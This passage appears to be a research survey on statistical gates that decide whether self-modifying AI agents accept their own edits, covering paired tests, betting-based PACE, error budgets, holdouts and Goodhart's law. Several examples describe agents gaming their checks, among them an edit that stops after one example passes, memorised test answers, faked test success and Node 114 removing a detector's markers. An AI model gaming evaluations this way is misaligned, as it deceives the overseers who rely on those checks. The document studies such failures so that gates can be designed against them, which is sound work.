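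*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a harmful edit that a greedy gate accepted in an agent that writes programs. The edit told the agent to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, which raised the average from 60.5% to 64.5%. On 300 problems that the gate had not used, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. On one of those problems, the edited agent's program got the first example right and the second one wrong.

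### Counting only the tasks where the versions differ

A paired test runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they get the same result. If the candidate is no better, it wins each remaining task with probability at most one half. The gate calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce at least as many wins (the p-value) and accepts the candidate if it is below a chosen level, usually 5%. A candidate that wins seven of eight tasks has a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035, and passes, while one that wins six has a p-value of 0.14 and fails. The programming agent's four wins and two losses give a p-value of 0.34, so a paired test would have rejected that edit.

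Testing both versions on the same tasks removes a large source of noise. If each version were tested on a different set of 40 bugs, one set might be easier than the other, and the gap between the scores of two equally good versions would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 bugs. If both are tested on the same 40 bugs and their results differ on eight, the standard deviation is about 2.8.

The calculation requires the gate to fix the number of tasks in advance. A clear result may come early, and stopping then would save model calls. But if the gate recalculates after each disagreement and accepts as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, it will accept a useless edit about 10% of the time within 18 disagreements. This error rate keeps growing the longer the test continues.

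### Betting on the candidate

PACE, ZayxShawn's proposed gate, avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. Whenever the two versions differ on a task, it multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate won and by 0.5 if the candidate lost. It accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

The gate may stop at any point, for the following reason:

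1. If the candidate is no better, the average multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. The expected wealth therefore never rises above 1.
2. Stopping doesn't change this. Once the gate stops, its wealth stays where it is, which is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on.
3. Let P be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20. Since wealth is never negative, the runs that stop there contribute at least 20 × P to the expected wealth.
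4. So 20 × P can't exceed 1, and P is at most 5%.

Statisticians call a running score with this property an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that stopping when the score reaches 1/α keeps the error rate to at most α. Betting is the special case in which the evidence is a product of one-round bets, as *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) explains. The argument holds only if a useless candidate has no better than an even chance on each new disagreement, whatever happened before, and reusing the same tasks throughout a run can break that condition.

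Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. The table shows how many wins each gate requires for a given number of losses.

| Losses | Greedy gate | Paired test at 5% | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 13 |

### Gains that the betting test misses

PACE's stricter requirement lowers its power, which is the probability of accepting a candidate that really is better. The helpful line from the earlier example, which wins each disputed bug with probability five in eight, passes the paired test 14% of the time. It passes PACE only 2% of the time, because it must win all eight disputed bugs.

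Running more tasks helps only if the candidate wins often enough. A loss halves the wealth, and it takes about 1.71 wins to make up for it, so the wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of disagreements (1.71 out of every 2.71). Below that rate the wealth shrinks, and the candidate can pass only through a lucky streak. Even with unlimited tasks, the chance that PACE accepts a candidate is less than one in two if it wins 60% of disagreements, and less than one in six if it wins 55%.

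Such candidates can be worth having. If the two versions differ on a fifth of all tasks and the candidate wins 60% of those, it gains four percentage points overall. A paired test fixed in advance at 100 disagreements would accept that candidate about 62% of the time, but would require about 500 tasks.

With smaller bets, the gate can detect smaller gains. If it multiplies by 1.1 and 0.9 instead, its wealth grows for any candidate that wins more than about 52.5% of disagreements, but it needs 32 straight wins to reach 20. Gao and colleagues split the starting wealth equally among four bet sizes, from 0.10 to 0.75. The 5% limit still holds, because an average of fair bets is also fair. With PACE's threshold, eight straight wins would still be enough, and any candidate above about 52.5% would pass given enough tasks.

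### PACE's two experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on primary-school maths problems. The gates used the same 40 development problems in every round. A separate set of 120 audit problems, which the gates did not use, determined whether a commit was false.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a planted harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so each of the five runs per setting had one large gain available among many doubtful edits. The greedy gate made about three commits per run, of which 42% were false with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion one. PACE committed only the real improvement in every run. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 57 points under both gates. The larger model gained 74 points under PACE and 54 under greedy, but greedy's results varied so much that five runs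 are too few to establish a difference between the averages. With the smaller model, PACE also evaluated 18% fewer problems because it could stop early.

An ordinary paired test did equally well on commits and accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that betting was necessary. The planted gain was also unusually easy to detect. With a milder planted instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points and greedy captured all 18, but 17% of greedy's commits were false.

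The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models' answers were partly random. Greedy made the 13 to 21 commits per run described earlier, while PACE averaged at most 0.3 per run. With three runs per model, that is one commit for each of the two smaller models and none for the largest. The audit seems to have labelled both commits false. A gate that rejected everything would have done slightly better, so this experiment shows only that PACE resists noise.

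These results come from one independent author, who tested only prompt edits, using one proposer and one family of small models. ZayxShawn argues that the same gate would work for edits to code or skills, but hasn't tested this. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 20 useless candidates could produce one false commit on average.

### A second test, on larger models

Gao and colleagues ran something close to a replication, using PACE with its original settings as a comparison for their own gate, which limits errors over a whole run. Each gate based its decisions on up to 40 tasks per round for 30 rounds, with five runs per setting, and they scored the results on 300 other tasks. HotpotQA asks questions that draw on several articles, DROP tests reading with some arithmetic, and APPS contains programming problems. Each cell gives greedy's result first, then PACE's.

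| Benchmark and model | Commits that were false | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% / 0% | 40% / 13% | 7.9 / 10.2 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 45% / 7% | 58% / 16% | 20.7 / 26.4 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35% / 0% | 60% / 7% | 36.2 / 29.7 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 37% / 0% | 56% / 5% | 15.2 / 13.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% / 0% | 51% / 5% | 33.9 / 28.7 |
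| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 50% / 0% | 38% / 4% | 28.0 / 26.2 |

PACE kept its low rate of false commits, but it rejected most of the improvements, and greedy finished higher in four of the six settings. The comparison may exaggerate how many improvements PACE missed, since it counted any candidate that scored higher on the 300 tasks as "improving", including some that were only lucky. It may also overstate PACE's final gains, because the starting agent had deliberate flaws, such as an instruction to answer with the first title shown, and a gate could gain a lot by accepting just a few large repairs. PACE's clearest advantage was stability. Its runs hardly fell from their best score, while greedy's fell by 3 to 8 points on average.

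*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from caution. Its gate uses a paired significance test that counts a loss more heavily than a win, and it limits how many previously solved tasks an edit may break. If a loss counts double, for example, the candidate must show that it wins more than two thirds of the tasks on which its results differ from the current agent's. At the 5% level, that takes at least eight wins, even with no losses. Agents using this gate scored higher than agents using a greedy gate in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, by 8.73 points on average. The paired comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.20 of those points. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so luck may explain some of the differences.

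The benefit was largest on the benchmarks where greedy's edits had broken the largest number of already solved tasks, which may partly explain why the two studies differ. A strict gate helps more when bad edits do lasting damage. When bad edits do little damage and the proposer often finds real improvements, rejecting most of those improvements can do more harm than the bad edits would have.

### Acceptance rules in current systems

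Many recent systems add conditions to the greedy rule without calculating a p-value:

- A split-half gate divides the tasks in two. It accepts if neither half gets worse and at least one improves. *Masked Erosion* studies this as a simplified version of the rule in a system called Self-Harness, which also repeats runs that involve chance.
- *HarnessEvolve* (2026) requires accuracy on the current batch to rise by a set margin and allows no recent batch to fall by more than a set tolerance. A separate judge model rejects edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness.
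- The "Two-Gate" rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires enough gain on tasks that the incumbent failed and limits the change on tasks that it solved. It also requires a positive lower bound on the overall gain, which takes sampling error into account.
- The gate that Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built replays up to three past sessions that failed and up to two "protected" sessions that had gone well in some respect. At least one failed session must improve by 0.05 on the measure that prompted the edit, and no measure may fall by 0.05 or more in any session.

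Splitting a small batch offers little protection against noise. If four of the eight disputed bugs fall in each half, the formula in *Masked Erosion* gives a 33% chance of accepting a worthless edit, compared with 36% for the greedy gate. With very large batches, the split-half gate's chance falls to about 25%, while the greedy gate's rises toward 50%.

Replaying old sessions can reveal damage that a test on the original failure would miss. Of the 383 proposals that Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected after replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. Some of these may have been false alarms, because the gate makes many comparisons and the researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same result. If the gate compares four measures in each of five sessions, and each comparison has an independent 5% probability of exceeding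 the margin by chance, it will reject a harmless edit 64% of the time.

When replay was impossible, the gate used the next three sessions instead. There was no earlier record to compare them with, so the rule treated the failure as having happened every time before the edit, and an edit passed unless the failure recurred in all three sessions. A useless edit aimed at a failure that affects one session in five would pass 99% of the time. The gate rejected no edits on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable.

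Agents with the full system scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test the same agents with every proposed change accepted, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

### What the test tasks leave out

A gate can get every comparison right and still miss a rare failure. If an edit makes the bug-fixing agent delete a user's file once in 500 tasks, a 40-bug test has about an 8% chance of triggering the deletion. Even if the deletion occurs, the repair score records no loss as long as the agent also fixes the bug. If the fix fails, PACE counts one ordinary loss, which two more wins will outweigh. Larger samples aren't always safer, because they can make it easier to detect the small gain in score from deleting a safeguard, and the gate may then accept that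 edit.

Effects that build up over time are also hard to detect. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna went from 13 rules in force early in the run to about 70, each of which had passed the gate individually. Over the same period, its score fell from 0.017 above the unmodified agent's to 0.016 below it. The rules may have conflicted with one another or taken up too much of the model's attention, but the data don't show which. The system retested the whole set of rules on stored cases, but it looked for large drops in individual cases and missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

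The test tasks also have to resemble the work the agent will do later. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that improved its score on a set of 20 questions by storing one of them, about a Lady Gaga remix album, with its answer. The agent then retrieved this memory for a different question that also contained the word "album", and dropped the article it needed as evidence. Over the 100 test questions, 13 scores fell and none rose. Requiring more wins on the original 20 questions would not have exposed those failures.

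## Controlling errors over many proposed changes

A gate that accepts 5% of worthless candidates will probably make no mistake in its first ten decisions, but it will make several over a long run. If it tests 100 worthless candidates, and the tests are independent and all work as designed, it will make five false commits on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Reusing the test data causes a separate problem, because a proposer that sees the verdicts gradually fits its edits to the particular bugs in the test. The 5% error rate holds only if those bugs did not influence the candidate. If they did, a worthless candidate may pass much more often.

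The two problems need different remedies. If the gate used new bugs for every candidate, the proposer couldn't adapt to them, but the chance of a false commit over 100 worthless candidates would still be 99.4%. Lowering the error rate to 0.05% per test would bring that chance to just under 5%, but reusing bugs could still make the true error rate higher than the stated one.

### The best of 100 equal candidates

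When a gate picks the highest of several noisy scores, the winner usually looks better than it is, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 100 candidates would each fix half of all bugs, and the gate tests each candidate on 40 bugs. A single score then has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, and the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The top scorer therefore appears to fix about 70% of bugs instead of 50%. This assumes the scores vary independently. The effect is smaller when the candidates are edits to the same prompt, because they usually succeed on many of the same tasks.

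Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four new instructions, and a greedy gate adopted the best one if it beat the current one. The gate used the same tasks in every round, and the researchers checked the results on 600 separate tasks. With 16 tasks in the gate, the final gate score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate tasks. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

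Such a loop can report progress when it has made none. In one experiment, a newer model started from an already good instruction. With 16 tasks, the loops reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two benchmarks, but accuracy on unused tasks fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other. GEPA, an established prompt optimizer, also overstated its gains when it selected prompts on 16 tasks. Its own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting benchmark, but the real gain was 19.2. GEPA's published results don't have this bias, because its developers measured them on separate test sets.

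### How much a proposer can learn from accept and reject

The damage from reuse has a limit, because a proposer can't learn much from a single accept-or-reject verdict. The limit comes from counting the candidates that the verdicts could lead to:

1. Suppose the proposer makes any random choices it needs before the run starts. Its next candidate then depends only on the verdicts so far. After k verdicts, there are at most 2^k possible candidates, and this list does not depend on which tasks are in the test.
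2. For any one candidate on that list, the probability that its score on n tasks exceeds its true success rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
3. The probability that this happens for any candidate on the list is therefore at most 2^k × e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n]

With 1,000 tasks and no earlier verdicts, there is a 95% probability that the score is at most 3.9 points too high. After 20 verdicts the limit is 9.2 points, and after 100 it is 19.0 points. Keeping the limit at 5 points after 100 verdicts would take about 14,500 tasks.

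These are worst cases, and a proposer that mostly ignores the verdicts will adapt far less. But a gate still shouldn't reveal more than it needs to. If it reported exact scores, each answer could take any of 1,001 values, and the limit after only 20 answers would be about 27 points.

### Fresh tasks, the reusable holdout and the Ladder

The simplest protection against reuse is to test each candidate on new tasks, but 100 candidates with 40 tasks each would require 4,000 tasks. A designer can use fewer new tasks by screening candidates on old ones first and testing only those that look promising on new ones.

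The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets a system ask many questions about one hidden test set. The designer divides the tasks into a practice set, which the proposer may study, and a hidden set. For each candidate, the system does the following:

1. It calculates the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, it reports the practice score. The proposer could have calculated that score itself, so it learns only that the sets roughly agree.
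3. If the scores differ by more, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed allowance. When the allowance is gone, the designer has to replace the hidden set.

The system also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single task has much influence on the answers. Suppose the threshold is four points. If a candidate scores 62% on the practice set and 60% on the hidden set, the system reports 62%. If it scores 75% on the practice set and 60% on the hidden set, the system reports a score near 60%, which reveals that the candidate had adapted to the practice set. The method works best with large test sets. With 40 bugs, sampling error is about eight points, so a threshold wide enough to ignore that error would miss much of the adaptation.

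Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder in the same year, for competitions in which people submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder keeps the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step. If a new entry beats that score by at least one step, the Ladder publishes the new rounded score. Otherwise it publishes the old one again, so the entrant can't tell how far the new entry fell short.

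The step also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the incumbent starts at 55% and the step is five points, the gate can accept at most nine changes before the score reaches 100%. Over 100 proposals, this leaves about 4 × 10^12 possible histories of verdicts and rounded scores, compared with about 10^30 sequences of unrestricted verdicts. By the same counting argument, the limit on error with 1,000 tasks falls from 19 points to about 13. But the gate rejects any single change that adds only three or four points, even if the gain is real.

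### Limiting what the agent can become

Designers can also limit the set of candidates. If the proposer can only switch ten features of the harness on or off, there are 1,024 possible agents, and a test on 1,000 tasks measures all of them to within 7.3 points, with 95% probability. This bound holds even if the proposer sees every verdict and score, because it can still only propose one of those 1,024 agents.

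Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a general version for agents that learn to classify data. They measure the capacity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. In one example, an agent uses a polynomial to separate points on a line into two groups and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. Polynomials of degree d can label some set of d + 1 points in every possible way, so if the degree keeps rising, the agent can eventually fit any labels, even random ones. A good fit then gives no reason to expect good results on new data.

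Wang and colleagues prove that successful learning can be guaranteed for every possible data distribution only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the classifiers the agent could reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions can together form a very flexible family. They therefore propose a gate with two conditions. It has the same name as the "Two-Gate" rule described earlier, which had no capacity limit.

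- The candidate must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with capacity no higher than K.
- On the validation data, the candidate's error rate must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest measurement error to expect anywhere in the family, and τ is the smallest real gain that the designers want.

The margin includes 2ε because the measured error rate may be too low by ε for the candidate and too high by ε for the incumbent. If both measurements are within ε of the true rates, every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least τ. Designers can then use the same validation set for any number of proposals, as long as they set the family and thresholds before looking at it. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error rate starts at 45%, the best member of the family has an error rate of 25%, and τ is two percentage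 points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

For harness edits the margin can be too large to use. In the example with ten switches, ε is 7.3 points, so a candidate would have to score almost 15 points higher, plus τ, to be accepted. The margin is even larger for text edits. A ten-word instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^40 possible forms, which raises ε on 1,000 tasks to about 22 points. These limits are also pessimistic for many real systems, because large neural networks often do well on new data despite their high capacity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

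### Dividing an error budget

To control errors from repetition, designers can set an error budget for the whole run and divide it among the tests. If the run will have at most 100 tests, each can have an error rate of 0.05/100, or 0.05%. If nobody knows how many there will be, the rates have to shrink so that their sum never exceeds the budget. One such schedule is

α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

for the k-th test. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K rates add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. The total stays below 5% however long the run continues.

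Later candidates therefore need more evidence. At the ordinary 5% level, a paired test accepts a candidate after five wins and no losses. Under this schedule, the first candidate needs six straight wins, the tenth needs 12 and the hundredth needs 18. Dividing the budget equally among 100 tests would require 11 straight wins from every candidate, so the shrinking schedule favors early proposals.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

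Wu and colleagues use such a budget in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. In the September 2026 revision, their main theorem says that the probability of any false commit over the entire run is at most δ, if two conditions hold:

- Given everything that has happened before test k, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most α_k.
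- The rates α_k add up to at most δ, and the gate sets each one before it sees that test's results.

The proof adds up the risks from each test. Test k produces a false commit with probability at most the average value of α_k, so the probability of any false commit during the run is at most the sum of these averages. This holds even if the tests are dependent and each candidate depends on everything that happened before. But the first condition can fail if the gate reuses its test tasks, so a budget alone doesn't solve the reuse problem. The gate has to freeze the candidate before it draws the test data.

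If the objective also stays the same and the system installs exactly the version it tested, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never gets worse by that objective. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever improve, and its conditions may be hard to meet in deployment. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate but points out that a self-modifying agent may generate its own data and evaluations. Whether the classical guarantees still hold then is treated as an open question.

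Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a numerical task in which the true effect of every change was known. The system calculated 36 integrals and had seven settings for how finely to divide the interval. In each of 40 rounds, it considered moving one or two settings up or down. Its score was the share of integrals it calculated accurately enough. Every gate in the test first screened the proposed move with eight comparisons. One gate accepted any move that passed, and the others ran a stricter test on up to 1,024 further comparisons.

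| Gate | Runs with a false commit | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% per test | 0 of 2,000 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation under an error budget | 0 of 2,000 | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The budgeted gate made far fewer false commits than screening alone, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons and its final score was less than two points higher. The starting score was 47.2%. Plain confirmation at 5% per test did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports a second test on new data but gives no reason to add a budget. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even screening alone made no false commits, and all three gates finished with the same score.

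They also ran simulations with many useless candidates, where the budget reduced the share of runs with a false commit from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all of the avoided commits were changes with no effect. The budget's drawback depended on the size of the available improvements. When the largest possible gain was 0.25 per change, the budgeted gate finished about 4% lower than per-test confirmation. When it was 0.10, the gate accepted 0.3 useful changes per run instead of 1.3 and lost about three quarters of the total gain. A budget that mainly prevents harmless changes is not worth that loss, unless each extra change adds complexity or has some other drawback that the score doesn't measure.

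The revision also includes a short run in which a system trained an image classifier and proposed new learning rates. The first candidate beat its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws and lost on 954, so the gate accepted it. The next had scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but on new draws it won 401 times and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. Both tests drew at random from the same pool of about 50,000 images, so each is a valid test of accuracy on that pool, provided each draw is new and the candidate is fixed beforehand. The tests don't show that an agent tuned to the pool over many rounds would do as well on other images.

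Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements. For example, older graphs labelled some changes to an image classifier as accepted, although the statistical bounds shown did not support accepting them.

### Why later improvements are harder to accept

Each test loses power as its error rate shrinks. Wu and colleagues calculated the power for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per test. The last column gives the highest power that any test could have under the same limits.

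| Position in the run | Allowed error rate | Power of their betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no shared budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st test | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd test | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th test | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th test | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help early on, but by the 40th test even the best one would miss this candidate 96% of the time. Every worthless proposal the gate tests uses up part of the budget, so a proposer that submits many bad ideas makes it harder for its later good ones to pass.

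Regulators of medical software face a similar problem, because a company may want to update an approved prediction model many times. Wu and colleagues credit a 2021 study by Feng, Emerson and Simon with identifying the decline in approval power as the error allowance runs out. Feng, Emerson and Simon also examined what happens if a regulator instead accepts any update that is not much worse than the last version. Small losses can then accumulate, which they call bio-creep. If each update may lose one point, twenty approved updates could lose twenty points in total. Comparing each update with earlier approved versions can expose this decline, much as Milawa checks every new version against Level 1.

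A gate can keep its power if it collects more evidence as the run continues, and the required amount grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one standard test, by which 1,800 tasks are enough to detect an average gain of ten points 80% of the time at the 5% level. About 3,300 tasks are enough for the tenth test in the budget, and about 4,500 for the hundredth. If the number of tasks per test never grows, acceptances eventually stop, even if real improvements keep arriving. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests that record only wins and losses and have a fixed maximum size, but the proof gives no useful estimate of when acceptances will stop.

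Improvements also tend to get smaller as an agent gets better, because an agent that already solves 98% of its tasks can gain at most two percentage points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, in the worst case, the expected number of candidate runs needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap. In one case constructed for the paper, the number of test tasks that suffices grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

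The same paper shows that a cautious gate can reject many promising edits. A model proposed 288 harness edits for data-science programming problems, and the gate tested them on 48 problems and accepted two. On separate problems, with three new runs each, between 26% and 39% of the edits appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. These percentages are very uncertain, and an edit could meet the target without producing an overall gain. But further runs confirmed that one rejected edit gained at least 5.5 points on a fixed set of problems. The gate had estimated that this edit gained 14.6 points on previously failed problems, but rejected it because the lower end of the uncertainty range was 3.8 points and the rule required five.

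### Do stricter gates produce better agents?

Preventing false commits is useful only if it makes the final agent better or safer. Hu and Tang tested this in a preregistered study that compared complete runs under greedy and stricter gates on reused test sets. With 16 tasks, a gate that used earlier runs to estimate how often proposals help finished 2.1 points below greedy on average. A gate that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. On the question-sorting benchmark, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points of the available gain with one model and 12.3 with another.

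One possible reason is that reusing test tasks can make a greedy gate stricter over time. Suppose the incumbent truly solves 55% of tasks but got a lucky 65% on the test set. A candidate that truly solves 60% will usually score below 65%, so the gate will usually reject it, along with most useless candidates. The data are consistent with this explanation. With 16 tasks, when a commit replaced an already selected incumbent, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh tasks. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and the effect also blocks real improvements, so it isn't a reason to prefer reused data.

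These findings are less favorable to strict gates than some earlier ones. ZayxShawn found that greedy gates damaged agents when no real gain was available. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the registered study, where greedy runs on a bank-query benchmark ended only 0.6 points below their start. All these experiments changed only instructions, mostly for small models, so they don't show how much a strict gate helps with riskier edits, such as changes to file access.

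There is little evidence yet from larger agents. Sengupta reports that adding a set of mechanisms raised the number of software repair tasks solved from 24 to 28 of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run. The runs also left out the component that tests harness edits against an error budget, because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about it.

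More test tasks helped in some cases. On the question-sorting benchmark, increasing the greedy gate's test set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with another. On primary-school maths, the larger set made no clear difference. Each test with the larger set meant running sixteen times as many tasks.

A less demanding precaution is to keep some tasks out of the loop and use them only to check its reported progress. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 such tasks, which added about a tenth to the evaluation needed for a loop with 16 tasks. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real gain of a few points, and measuring such a gain would take several hundred tasks. The tasks also remain an independent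 check only if their results never influence which changes the gate accepts.

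## What happens when changes are optimised to pass the test

Larger samples, paired tests and error budgets protect a gate against luck, but not against a change that scores well for the wrong reason, because such a change scores just as well on new tasks. Suppose an edit makes the bug-fixing agent's test program report success without running the tests. The agent will then appear to fix all 40 bugs, or all 4,000 if the gate uses that many, and a stricter test will only strengthen the apparent evidence for a gain that doesn't exist. Edits like this may be very rare among ordinary proposals, but they can become common when a process keeps whatever passes and builds on it.

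### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control.

Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, all of which can occur in the bug-fixing agent's loop.

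Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, as in the winner's curse. Every imperfect measure is subject to it, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the agent outside the range in which the measure was informative. Suppose a reviewer model scores each fix, and ordinary fixes with longer explanations are better because an agent that understands the bug has more to explain. After 200 commits that favour long explanations, the agent may write ten pages about a one-line fix, and length no longer indicates a better fix. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and considers extremal failures harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

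In causal Goodhart, a change affects the measure without affecting the goal. For example, careful agents may write more tests and fix more bugs, since care leads to both. Telling an agent to write five tests per fix raises the number of tests but doesn't make the agent more careful. The most direct form is to set the measure itself, like a teacher who alters grades. Node 114 came close to this when it removed the markers its detector looked for.

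Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A proposer trained to get its changes accepted has a similar incentive, because training rewards anything that raises acceptance.

Using more test tasks reduces the regressional error, but it does not correct a reviewer that overvalues long explanations or a proposer that has learned to write them.

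### How much of a measured gain is real

For the regressional case, there is a simple formula. Let a candidate's measured gain M be its true gain G plus an error X. If G and X are independent and both follow normal distributions, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(X)]

Suppose the true gains from an agent's edits average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement errors average zero with a standard deviation of 6. The fraction of a measured gain that is real, on average, is 9/(9 + 36), or one fifth. A measured gain of 10 points then means an average real gain of 2, and a measured gain of 20 means an average real gain of 4. With four times as many test tasks, the standard deviation of the error falls to 3 and the fraction rises to one half. In this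 model, selecting edits with higher measured gains still produces higher real gains on average, although much of the measured gain is error.

The benefit of selection can vanish, however, if very large errors are not rare enough. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of the true gains and have sufficiently heavier tails than the gains, the average true gain of accepted candidates returns to the average for all candidates as the required score rises.

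Suppose an agent edits programs to make them faster, and the gate measures how many seconds each edit saves. Half of the edits really save five seconds, and the other half save nothing. The table shows what share of the accepted edits really save time under two kinds of measurement error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The heavy-tailed errors are always at least 10 seconds, and exceed x seconds with probability 100/x².

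| Measured saving required | Useful edits among those accepted, normal errors | Useful edits among those accepted, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 75% | 64% |
| 40 seconds | 88% | 57% |
| 100 seconds | 99% | 53% |

If measurement errors are normally distributed, an error of 100 seconds is far rarer than one of 95, so a useful edit's five-second advantage makes a large difference. Heavy-tailed errors of 95 and 100 seconds are almost equally likely, so the advantage hardly matters and even the strictest gate is barely better than chance.

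A repair rate can't exceed 100%, so errors in measuring it can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But a few very large errors can still cause similar problems. For example, an edit with a faked perfect score will rank above every candidate with a genuine score.

Both theorems also assume that the errors are independent of the true gains. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The gate measures a candidate without error if its true gain is more than 1 away from the average, and with an error whose standard deviation is 2 if it is closer. The errors average zero at every level of true gain, yet nearly all the candidates with extreme scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true gain of the candidates that pass falls to 0 as the required score rises. It actually approaches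 1, because better candidates within the noisy group need smaller errors to pass, but selection still can't produce the unlimited gains that independent errors would allow.

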